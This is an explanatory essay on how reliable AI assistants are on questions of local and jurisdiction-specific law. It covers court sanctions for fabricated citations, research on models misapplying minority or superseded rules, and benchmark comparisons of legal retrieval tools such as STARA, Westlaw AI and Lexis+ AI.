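The 933 misused citations do not show how common this kind of error is. In the Maryland example, Pennsylvania's statute fully supports the statement about shared fault. A person classifying the case might call the citation misused because Pennsylvania's law does not apply, or might see nothing wrong with it.

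### Why sanctions are a poor measure of reliability

The number of cases can't be converted into an error rate because no one has a reliable figure for how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, including those that nobody challenged.

Stanford researchers have come closest to measuring how many filings are AI-assisted, though only for a few state courts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), almost no complaints from Santa Clara County showed signs of AI drafting in 2022, compared with over a third of those examined in 2026. But one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If 10 in every 1,000 complaints contained a citation fabricated by AI, the share of AI-assisted complaints with this problem would be 10% at the setting that flags the fewest complaints and about 1% at the setting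 that flags the most.

The federal figures have the same weakness. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports a study from MIT and the University of Southern California in which one in five complaints contained AI-generated text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag human writing. They also miss reworded AI text. In one test, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

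The cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. A search exposes a fabricated citation, but showing that a real authority does not apply requires some knowledge of the local law. Suppose lawyers file 100 fabricated citations and 1,000 passages that mistakenly apply another state's law, and court opinions discuss half of the fabrications and 2% of the wrong-state errors. The database would then contain 50 fabrications and 20 wrong-state errors, although wrong-state errors were ten times as common.

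A judge may never learn that an AI assistant left out a local requirement. If a brief lacks a required heading, a clerk may reject it and the lawyer may just file it again. A New York landlord who forfeits a deposit by relying on a 30-day deadline may never tell anyone where the advice came from. A client whose Maryland claim fails might sue the lawyer for malpractice years later, but that case would be about the lawyer's advice and need not mention AI. Alex Smith of iManage, a legal software company, told Goodman something similar about contracts, where nobody may discover a mistake until something goes wrong. Opposing lawyers, by contrast, have a reason to look for errors in a brief.

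Courts can also punish lawyers who stated the law correctly. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* criticizes heavy sanctions against lawyers at a nationally prominent firm whose motions, by its account, did not misstate the law and had errors only in the citations. A client could safely have relied on the legal rule in those motions. An answer that gives the Maryland client a genuine Pennsylvania citation might never lead to a sanction, even though the client could not rely on it.

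The size of a penalty reflects the lawyer's conduct more than the software's performance. Judges look closely at how lawyers respond once someone points out the error. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much less common after a prompt admission, and more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations or shifted the blame. The seriousness of the original error also mattered, and nearly every major error had serious consequences. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Penalties also don't match the harm to clients. Wilson's fabricated cases cost her $7,500, while her handling of the roofing dispute led to a judgment more than 80 times as large.

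A buyer also can't use the database to compare products. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the 117 that named one, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 mentioned Claude, while some 30 to 40 named products sold to lawyers. ChatGPT could lead this list because it makes more errors or because more people use it. The lawyers who get caught may also differ from the rest of the profession. In an October 2025 analysis of the database, Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, found that 90% of the firms involved were solo or small practices. Their lawyers may have had weaker tools, less time or fewer colleagues to check their work.

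### Whether sanctions deter

More errors reached the courts over the first three years, when there should have been fewer if sanctions made lawyers check more carefully. By Vaquill's count, US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by mid-October. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) found in April that penalties and cases were rising together. Charlotin told its reporter that he had ten cases from ten different courts in one day.

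These figures don't prove that sanctions fail, because AI use was growing too. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and each became half as likely to file a fabricated citation, the number of cases would still rise fivefold. Some of the growth may also reflect better record-keeping, since Charlotin had to find the cases from 2023 and 2024 after the fact.

More recently, the number of cases appears to have started falling. Robert gives Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to about November 23. But counts for recent quarters are always incomplete because cases take time to reach the database. It held 712 cases at the end of 2025, but by October 2026 it held 939 from before 2026, so nearly a quarter of those had been missing at the end of 2025. Another 59 cases would bring the third quarter level with the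 second.

The delay probably does not explain the whole decline. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, little more than half the third quarter's total. The database's growth has also slowed, from 5.5 cases a day in the first half of the year to 3.7 in the autumn. That rate does not depend on when the courts decided the cases, but it does depend on how hard Charlotin looks for them. A real fall in the number of detected cases therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

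Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools. But Demir cites evidence that the rate of fabricated citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The newest model mentioned there, GPT-5.1, came out in 2025, so better models could still have caused a decline during 2026. Sanctions and new filing rules could also have contributed. Comparing courts with heavy and light penalties might separate these causes, but it would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each court received.

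Sanctions are least likely to deter people without lawyers, who make up 59% of the US entries. A court can fine them or dismiss their cases, but they have no law license to suspend, and many do not know that AI can invent a case. Their share of non-prisoner federal civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Pro Se Automation*. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes them as least equipped to detect a fabricated citation and describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied.

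Lawyers have less excuse, but knowing the risk has not always stopped them from filing AI output unchecked. In a case described in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion.

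Sanctions for fabricated cases may not prevent mistakes about local law. A firm that fears a penalty might buy software that confirms every citation exists, which would prevent another *Mata* but would not help the client in Maryland. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in an order quoted by the law firm Steptoe that checking whether citations are real and roughly on point is insufficient, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". This would still not be enough if the lawyer read only Pennsylvania law.

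## What models get wrong when they answer from memory

When an assistant gives Pennsylvania's rule to the client hurt in Maryland, the model may never have learned Maryland's rule (ignorance), or it may have learned the rule but produced the more common one anyway (interference). Both lead to the same answer of $80,000, so a user can't tell from the answer alone which one occurred. A larger model or more training text can reduce ignorance, but interference can persist even when the question states the correct rule.

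### Why models learn rare facts poorly

The classic evidence on what models don't know comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of questions. They counted a document as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

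People who had the source text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model had already got most of those wrong.

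This fits how training works, since each passage shifts the model's numbers only slightly. A county ordinance may produce three or four of these shifts, and training on other text can partly undo them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the ways models lose rare knowledge. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), its list includes dilution of the training signal, interference between stored facts, and compression of a model after training. A model that has lost a deadline in one of these ways will usually still state one, partly because training tends to reward guessing, as a later section explains.

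Nobody has repeated the document count for statutes in the training data of the models lawyers use, because the companies don't publish that data. Still, Alabama's deposit deadline presumably appears in far fewer documents than California's.

### What newer models still miss

Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend line for rare facts and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters, over five million times BLOOM's size, to match people on such facts. (They give the figure as a quadrillion in their introduction.) BLOOM is long obsolete, and the forecast now looks too pessimistic, because models a tiny fraction of that size have since learned a great many rare facts.

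When current models fail to answer from memory, they have often stored the fact but can't recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to where the fact appeared and checked whether it could complete it. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions and required it to answer each one correctly most of the time.

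By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage differed little between the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages (94.5%) and the most-viewed fifth (99.5%), but recall differed much more. When it answered immediately, it could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed pages. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap, raising the figures to about 83% and 96%.

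GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text (83%) than when it reversed that order (74%). With legal questions, a model might similarly give the right answer to "How long does an Alabama landlord have?" but leave Alabama out when someone asks which states allow 60 days.

These results probably overstate how well models know local law. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is more prominent than a city's administrative code, and other websites often copy the page. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well models recall academic papers and found that larger models recall more of the less-cited ones, but need disproportionate increases in capacity to do so. According to the paper, an average score across common and rare topics overstates reliability on the rare ones. An assistant's overall score on a legal test has the same problem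 if most of the questions concern large states.

A model may also recall only part of what it should. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models recalled all the correct answers or only some, using 1,094 questions about rare facts, each with more than one correct answer. The three strongest models gave at least one correct answer more than 97% of the time, but even the best of the very large open models gave the complete set only 52% of the time. The San Francisco tenant from the first section needs to know both the state's 21-day deadline and the interest that the city requires. A test that accepts any correct answer would pass a model that gave the deadline and left out the interest.

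### When a common rule gets in the way

Ignorance can't explain an error when the question contains the rule. Doyle and Tucker used this fact in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Colin Doyle teaches at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Aaron Tucker works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. They chose three areas of law:

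- damages, meaning the money a court awards for a loss;
- hearsay, which concerns the use of out-of-court statements as evidence;
- noncompete agreements, which restrict an employee from joining or starting a rival business.

Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 short fact patterns for each area. They prompted the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, stated a rule, and then gave the facts. The rule was a majority rule, a minority rule, or a hypothetical one that no state has adopted. They wrote the facts so that each rule gave a definite result and changing the rule changed the outcome.

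The Maryland client's facts would work in such a test. The majority rule gives the client $80,000 and Maryland's rule gives nothing. An invented rule that deducts twice the client's 20% share of the fault would give $60,000. The arithmetic is easy in all three cases, so a model that applied the stated rule would do equally well on each.

The models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules, and in between on invented ones. That order is informative because the simpler explanations predict different ones:

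| If accuracy depended on | Expected order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Applying the stated rule | No difference |
| How often the rule appears in training | Majority, minority, invented |
| Frequency, plus interference from the common rule | Majority, invented, minority is possible |

If rarity were the whole problem, models should have done worst on invented rules, which appear in no statute or case. They did not, and Doyle and Tucker conclude that common rules may interfere with the uncommon rules they contradict.

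Models have less trouble with an invented rule, even though it also contradicts the common one. One possible reason is that legal writing usually mentions a minority rule alongside the majority rule, as an exception to what most states do. The wording of a minority rule may therefore make a model more likely to give the majority outcome, while an invented rule has no such association. The study does not test this.

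Another possible explanation is that the minority rules in these three areas are harder to apply, or that the invented ones are unusually clear. Three areas of law and at most 36 fact patterns are too few to rule this out, and the abstract gives the order of the results but not the size of the gaps. A larger test could settle this by using many rules and checking that people find all three kinds equally easy to apply.

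Other research makes interference more plausible. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, by Co and Konuganti, tested models on a chess variant in which a capture also blows up the neighboring pieces. It used 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess would be a terrible blunder in atomic chess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made moves that reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules as under the ordinary ones. More reasoning narrowed the gap. Unlike the legal test, this one had no invented game for comparison, so some of the loss could come from unfamiliarity alone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also describes 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge.

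The likely cause of an error depends on the rule. Maryland's treatment of shared fault is a standard topic in American law schools, so a current model that gets it wrong was probably trained on many statements of the rule. San Francisco's interest requirement is much more obscure, and a model may never have learned it properly. Pasting the ordinance into the question should largely fix errors about the San Francisco rule. If Doyle and Tucker are right, pasting in Maryland's rule would help less than expected, which also matters for tools that search legal texts.

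Interference is also a reason to distrust high scores on general legal tests. Doyle and Tucker argue that tests built from common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in tax law, where scores can be inflated because the test material was in the model's training data.

### Applying the wrong version of a law

The strongest evidence that a model can learn a rule and still not use it comes from China. On January 1, 2021, the country's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. Courts still generally apply the old statutes to events before that date. A court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may therefore have to apply a repealed statute.

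*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the old statutes and half the Code. The researchers gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions the model identified correctly, in the right version, divided by the total number of provisions cited by the model, the court or both. A model therefore loses points for irrelevant provisions as well as for outdated or premature ones.

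All nine models in the main test scored at least 70% when the new law applied and less than 25% when the old law did. Results for four of them, and for two later models, were:

| Model and reasoning setting | New law applies | Old law applies | Old law applies, with a brief reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 84% | 14% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 82% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 80% | 3% | 39% |
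| GPT-5.4, high | 70% | 24% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 68% | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 72% | 32% | Not tested |

Applying the Code where an old statute governed accounted for 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model. The reverse error accounted for at most 14%.

Rarity is a poor explanation here, since China's old Contract Law dates from 1999 and lawyers wrote about it for two decades. When Huang and colleagues tested the models' knowledge separately, the models correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or the earlier statute 88% to 100% of the time, and scored above 80% on questions about when each version applies. Reminding the models to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive more than tripled Gemini's score (the table's last column), even though the reminder gave no rule for choosing between the versions. The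 models evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but did not apply it without a reminder.

Increasing reasoning effort was a less reliable fix than the reminder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41% on old-law cases at low effort and 33% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 3% at every setting. A model can reason at length from the wrong statute if nothing prompts it to check whether that statute applies.

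These figures come from one legal system and one unusually large reform, and answers were graded against what the courts cited. An American statute that changes a single number might cause fewer errors or more. But the same situation arises in *Silver v. Rudeen*, the Washington deposit case from the first section, where a model that defaulted to the newest law would give today's 30 days instead of the 14 that applied. Models can also make the opposite error, as in the California answer with the old subsection number. A user should therefore give the date of the events as well as the place, and ask which version of the law applied then.

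### Why accuracy differs between places

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of legal answers from memory, found that accuracy varied by place. It asked four models about randomly chosen US federal cases, for example whether a case existed and what it held. Error rates ranged from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). The models did better on newer cases and on cases from more prominent jurisdictions. As Curran and colleagues note, their knowledge also varied between the federal circuits, the regions covered by the federal appeals courts. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) gives one reason why models know some cases better than others: most cases never reach the Supreme Court, which makes them less likely to appear in training text. Newer models have replaced all four, so the error rates are out of date, and most of the questions concerned individual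 cases instead of the rules a client would ask about.

Curran and colleagues came closer to what clients ask. They took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment and family law and 25 on crime and traffic. They removed anything that revealed the location and asked each question as if it came from Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to give an answer, cite a specific provision and summarize it. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions behind 900 responses:

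| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of any kind | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| Major errors | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Errors, leaving out replies that no law applied | 50% | 61% | 68% |
| Different laws cited | 37 | 78 | 62 |

The lawyers counted an error when a model's summary did not match the provision it cited. They did not grade whether the answer was right. The correct 21-day answer counted as an error because it cited the old subsection number, so a 45% error rate does not mean that 45% of users would have received wrong advice. The lawyers also treated a reply saying that no law applied as free of error. Gemini gave that reply 75 times in 300 and Claude once. Gemini's error rate was 53%, slightly better than Claude's 56%, but excluding those replies raises it to 71% and leaves Claude's unchanged.

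Comparing places is more useful than looking at the individual rates, since the lawyers applied the same standard everywhere. The contrast is even sharper within Sydney. Of the responses that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal law covering most of Australia, 39% contained errors. All 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, contained errors. Some of these were minor, but 46 of the 59 errors in answers to Sydney housing questions were major.

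Curran and colleagues suggest that more people write about the law of a large jurisdiction, which gives models more to learn from. California has about 39 million residents and New South Wales about 8 million. This explanation also fits the difference between the federal and state laws, but it doesn't explain London's position, because England has more people than California. The dominance of American text on the English-language web might explain London's position, but Curran and colleagues did not measure that.

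Error rates may also differ because some places scatter their law across more statutes. In Los Angeles, the models could answer most family questions from a single Family Code, while in London they cited several different Acts. But London had a lower error rate than Sydney, even though its law was more scattered. The number of laws also depends partly on how the rules are grouped. California's Civil Code counts as one law but contains thousands of sections, and the model still has to find the right one. Three cities are too few to separate the effects of population, scatter and the amount of text online.

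Interference may also have contributed to the errors in Sydney. Several other Australian states have a Residential Tenancies Act too, but with different section numbers. A model could have learned all of these Acts fairly well and still attach Victoria's wording to a New South Wales section. Comparing the wrong summaries with the other states' Acts would show whether this happened.

All three models have since been replaced, and current models are much better at choosing the right answer. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max scored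 between 98% and 100% on multiple-choice questions that covered one jurisdiction at a time.

Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the test kept only questions whose answers three other models had agreed on. The same four models did much worse on citations, scoring between 46% and 61% on a scale that penalizes both wrong and missing authorities. A model can choose the right answer but cite the wrong law for it, which is another reason not to read the figures from Curran and colleagues as rates of wrong advice.

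When the models had to match each of three jurisdictions to its own conclusion, Claude got all three right 87% of the time, Gemini 41% and GPT-5.6 44%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that models confuse legal systems. Claude's result is less alarming because it matched each single jurisdiction correctly 92% to 96% of the time, and the 87% counts only answers with all three right. When Gemini or GPT-5.6 failed to get all three right, it nearly always got all three wrong, which is odd because confusing two jurisdictions would often leave the third correct. Trouble with the answer format could produce that pattern. The low scores are also odd because earlier versions of both models helped select the questions by agreeing on the answers. The test gives some evidence that models confuse jurisdictions, but the lowest scores may exaggerate the problem.

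In each of these tests, the question named the place or the case. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines what happens when a user doesn't name a country. The model has to infer one, and the language of the question influences its choice. A tenant in Texas who asks in Spanish could get an accurate account of another country's law.

### Asking the same question several times

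Curran and colleagues also found that the more often a model repeated a response, the less likely that response was to contain an error. They put every question to each model ten times, using the setting that should vary the output least, and still often got different responses. They graded the most common response and recorded how many of the ten matched it word for word. A user can look for such variation as a warning sign without knowing the law.

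The correlation between agreement and error rate was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell at every step as agreement rose. These figures appear to compare average error rates at the ten levels of agreement, so they overstate how well agreement predicts whether any single answer is right. The relationship was also weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, than for Claude or Gemini. It still makes sense, because one continuation dominates when a model has learned a fact well, whereas several are about equally likely when it has learned the fact weakly, and small variations can then change which one the model produces.

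The method fails under interference, when the dominant continuation is the wrong one. A model asked ten times about the client in Maryland could answer $80,000 ten times. Curran and colleagues did not separate errors of this kind, but the Chinese study offers some indirect evidence. Huang and colleagues measured how uncertain four open models were about the next word when their reasoning turned to which law applied. Without a reminder, the models were more certain and much less accurate. With the fuller of two reminders, Qwen3-30B's score on old-law cases rose from 2% to 45%, and its measured uncertainty rose by nearly half. This compares different prompts, not right and wrong answers to the same prompt, but it shows that a model can be confident and wrong about which law applies.

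A user who gets different answers to the same question therefore has good reason to look up the law, but consistent answers are a poor reason to skip that step. Someone repeating a question should start a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and compare the deadline and the section cited instead of the exact wording. If a San Francisco tenant gets three different interest rates, at least two of them are wrong for any given year. A figure that a Maryland client gets every time may still be wrong, because repetition shows only that the model is consistent.

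## What searching the law fixes and what it leaves wrong

Looking up the law improves a model's answers far more than asking it the same question again. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 research questions about US law. Each model answered both from memory and with tools for searching the web and a database of court opinions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a complete and correct answer to 8.7% of the questions from memory and 42.9% with the tools. The weakest model with tools did better than the strongest one without them.

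The errors that remain are often harder to spot. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), systems that use retrieval tend to cite real but outdated or incomplete documents instead of inventing authorities.

### Where a local rule can drop out

Suppose a Utah worker loses a full-time job and wants to know whether they can collect unemployment benefits while looking only for part-time work. Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal limits, and Utah's rule on part-time searches is in its regulations or policy documents, not in a statute. Answering the question with retrieval takes five steps: the developers choose the texts, the system searches them, it passes some of the results to the model, the model answers, and the model cites a source.

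A collection of statutes alone cannot supply Utah's rule, however good the search is. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found that STARA, a Stanford research tool that searched only statutes in the test, could not detect such rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada. For *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), Hariri and Ho collected the statutes of all 50 states but the regulations of only 45. They also had to work out which parts of each state's code covered unemployment, since Florida calls its program "Reemployment Assistance" and Kansas has an "Employment Security Act". San Francisco's interest requirement could not have come from either collection, because neither included city ordinances.

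To search the law, Hariri and Ho cut each section into passages of up to 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). In most of their tests, a separate model converted the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The system then picked the five passages closest to the question. A passage on the same topic can rank above the one that answers the question, particularly if the state words its rule unusually.

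STARA instead applies keyword filters and has a language model read every remaining provision. It still missed 69 rules, 24 of them on two questions: whether a part-time search is acceptable, and whether the state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. States word these rules in many different ways, and the filters sometimes removed the relevant provision before the model could read it. Missed provisions were also the main source of error in *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026), a test of a small model on Ontario's tenancy statute. The best version cited exactly the right provisions for 13 of 27 questions.

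The system then selects how much of the text it found to give the model. Hariri and Ho passed on the whole section containing each of the five passages. This keeps a rule together with an exception at the end of the same section, but an exception in another section is included only if the search finds that too. STARA reduces this problem by attaching definitions and cross-references to each provision beforehand. A limit on the number of passages can also exclude a local rule. If someone asks about a San Francisco deposit, all five passages could come from California's Civil Code, even if the collection includes the city's ordinance.

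The model can also misread the right text. Under one test in federal law, a business counts as an employer if it employed someone on 20 days in a year, each in a different week. Colorado's test is nearly the same, but Gemini 1.5 Flash took Colorado's threshold to be 20 days and the federal one to be 20 weeks, a difference that doesn't exist. Utah's statute on overpaid benefits is easy to misread in a similar way. It mentions errors by the agency, but a worker must still repay benefits if the agency caused the overpayment, and is spared only the agency's legal fees. Interference from a more common rule, described in the previous section, can add to these errors.

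Finally, the model can cite the wrong source. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand. The five sections retrieved included the right one 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time. Even when it did, its answer was correct only 79% of the time. In an example from *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, the system retrieved a British Columbia decision that named its court and province, then attributed it to the Yukon courts to fit the question. Because the case was real, a reader could have caught the error only by noticing which court decided it.

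A search that finds nothing relevant can also lead to a confident answer. Hariri and Ho told the models to treat the lack of a relevant source as a sign that the answer was no. When the models found none of the five sections relevant, they recognized only 12% of the rules that did exist. If the search missed Utah's regulation, the worker would thus read that Utah has no such rule, rather than that the assistant had not found one.

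### Why one overall score hides the differences between states

Hariri and Ho built their test, LaborBench, from the US Department of Labor's comparison of state unemployment laws. About half a dozen of the department's lawyers spend roughly six months on each edition, a 200-page set of tables with a row for each state. Hariri and Ho turned the tables into questions, such as whether a worker in a given state can have state income tax withheld from benefits. The results here come from the yes-or-no questions.

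They report a score called F1 because accuracy can mislead when most of the answers are the same. If 10 of the 50 states have a certain rule, a tool that answers no for every state is 80% accurate and finds none of the ten. Suppose another tool names 12 states, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are right, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of the real rules that it finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

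$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 8}{12 + 10} \approx 0.73.$$

A perfect tool scores 1, and the tool that answers no everywhere scores 0.

Retrieval raised the average F1 from 0.48 to 0.67. Most of the gain was in recall, which rose from 52% to 81%. Precision rose only from 45% to 57%, so more than four in ten yes answers were still wrong. The models found more of the rules that existed but were still bad at recognizing when a similar provision did not answer the question.

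With retrieval, F1 ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. A Virginia lawyer who knew only the average would have expected much better answers than the models gave. Some of this spread could be chance, since a later version of the test had only about 33 questions per state. F1 also tends to be higher in states where more of the correct answers are yes. All five models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

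Retrieval helped more in smaller states. It added 0.30 to the score for Idaho but only 0.05 for California. The correlation between state population and improvement was −0.40, or −0.58 without Texas, an outlier. This would make sense if models learn more about large states in training, which leaves less for retrieval to add. Hariri and Ho also tried 2,970 other measures of state politics and institutions, but none of them reliably predicted the improvement.

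### Westlaw AI, Lexis+ AI and STARA

The research services Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters) and Lexis (owned by LexisNexis) sell AI features that survey the law of all 50 states. Afane and colleagues tested these features and STARA, a tool some of them had helped develop, on 1,647 yes-or-no LaborBench questions covering 40 topics.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
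| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 0.41 |
| Best earlier retrieval system | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 0.81 |
| STARA, after corrections to the official answers | 92% | 94% | 89% | 0.91 |
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

The two commercial tools had opposite faults. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, with 596 apparent false positives. For example, it reported that 49 states had an alternative base period, a second way of counting wages for workers who earned too little in the usual period, while the Labor Department listed 38. Lexis+ AI had only 97 apparent false positives but missed most of the rules that existed. A lawyer can read the provisions behind a false yes and see that they don't support it, though this takes time. A false no gives the lawyer no provisions to check, so Lexis+ AI's errors are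 more dangerous for someone looking for an unusual local requirement.

One of the 40 topics was whether a state can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Alabama can, under section 25-11-14 of its code. STARA cited that section, Westlaw AI also answered yes but added irrelevant references, and Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list.

Alaska has no such law, but Westlaw AI answered that it does and cited three Alaska statutes and a regulation. These cover deductions for child support, arrangements with other states over unemployment benefits, recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits, and collection of overpaid food stamps within the food stamp program. None permits the deduction. A checker who confirmed only that the citations were real and came from Alaska would have accepted the answer. Westlaw AI made 20 errors of this sort on the food-stamp question alone.

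STARA made a similar mistake about Michigan, reading a provision on sharing information with the federal food stamp program as permission to make deductions. Although it works much better overall, it also cited another state's law in two answers across the test.

Westlaw AI's low score may be partly due to its 300-character limit on questions, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI. To fit the limit, the researchers had to cut most of the definitions and background. The full prompt on farm workers, for example, used over 1,500 characters to define a farm and agricultural labor and to explain what counted as a difference from federal law. Westlaw AI received only the federal thresholds and a short instruction.

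One of the prompts may also be wrong. In the appendix's example on alcohol and drug rules, the prompt for Westlaw AI is instead about whether a state considers earlier employers when a worker loses benefits for gross misconduct. This could be a mix-up in the appendix, but if Westlaw AI received that prompt, its answers on alcohol and drug rules should not count.

Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the user asked about at once. Users can survey every state or select up to three. Afane and colleagues asked it three questions about eight states both ways, and 12 of the 24 answers changed, including seven of the eight on whether unemployment law excludes members of the National Guard. Accuracy was 66% in the full survey and 83% with three states at a time. A lawyer who needs the law of one state should therefore ask about that state alone, though 24 answers are a small sample.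 Westlaw AI's answers did not change, but all 24 were "yes" and seven were wrong.

### Old rules in the current code

Many of STARA's errors involved provisions that no longer applied but were still printed in the code. Section 1423 of Vermont's unemployment law, which sets the earnings a worker needs to qualify for extended benefits, still includes an expired rule. One paragraph requires total wages of at least one and a half times the wages in the worker's best quarter, but only for benefit years that began between January 3, 1988 and March 6, 1993. The next paragraph, for later benefit years, requires total wages of more than 40 times the weekly benefit.

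Suppose a worker earned $15,000 in total, including $11,000 in the best quarter, and receives $300 a week. The old test requires $16,500, so the worker fails it. The current test requires more than $12,000, so the worker passes. An assistant could quote the old paragraph accurately from today's official code and still give the wrong answer. Opening the current text, as the first section recommended, protects against superseded copies. To avoid this mistake, the assistant must also read the dates inside the provision.

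In similar cases from Michigan and Indiana, STARA answered yes even though it stated that the rules applied only to claims before 2000 and 2012, respectively. The researchers counted these answers as errors, but the questions had not specified whether expired provisions should count, so the test was partly at fault. Someone asking an assistant the same thing can avoid the ambiguity by asking what rule applies to a claim filed today.

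### When the official answers are wrong

STARA had 181 apparent false positives, where it answered yes but the Labor Department's tables implied no. Afane and colleagues read the statutes behind all of them. In 135 cases, STARA was right and the department's lawyers had left out a real provision. Another 44 were reasoning errors, including those involving the expired provisions, and the last two were the answers that cited another state's law.

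Many of the omissions concerned when a state will let a worker keep overpaid benefits. For California, the department listed only financial hardship as a reason. Section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also protects a worker who was not at fault if recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", and lets the state waive repayment when the employer induced the overpayment. A worker who relied on the federal table might have repaid money unnecessarily. Michigan had nine omissions in 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none.

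The 135 corrections changed about 8% of the answer key, so a perfect tool would have scored only about 92% against the original answers. Tests of local law are especially prone to errors in the answer key, because the people who write it can overlook an unusual rule for the same reasons a model does.

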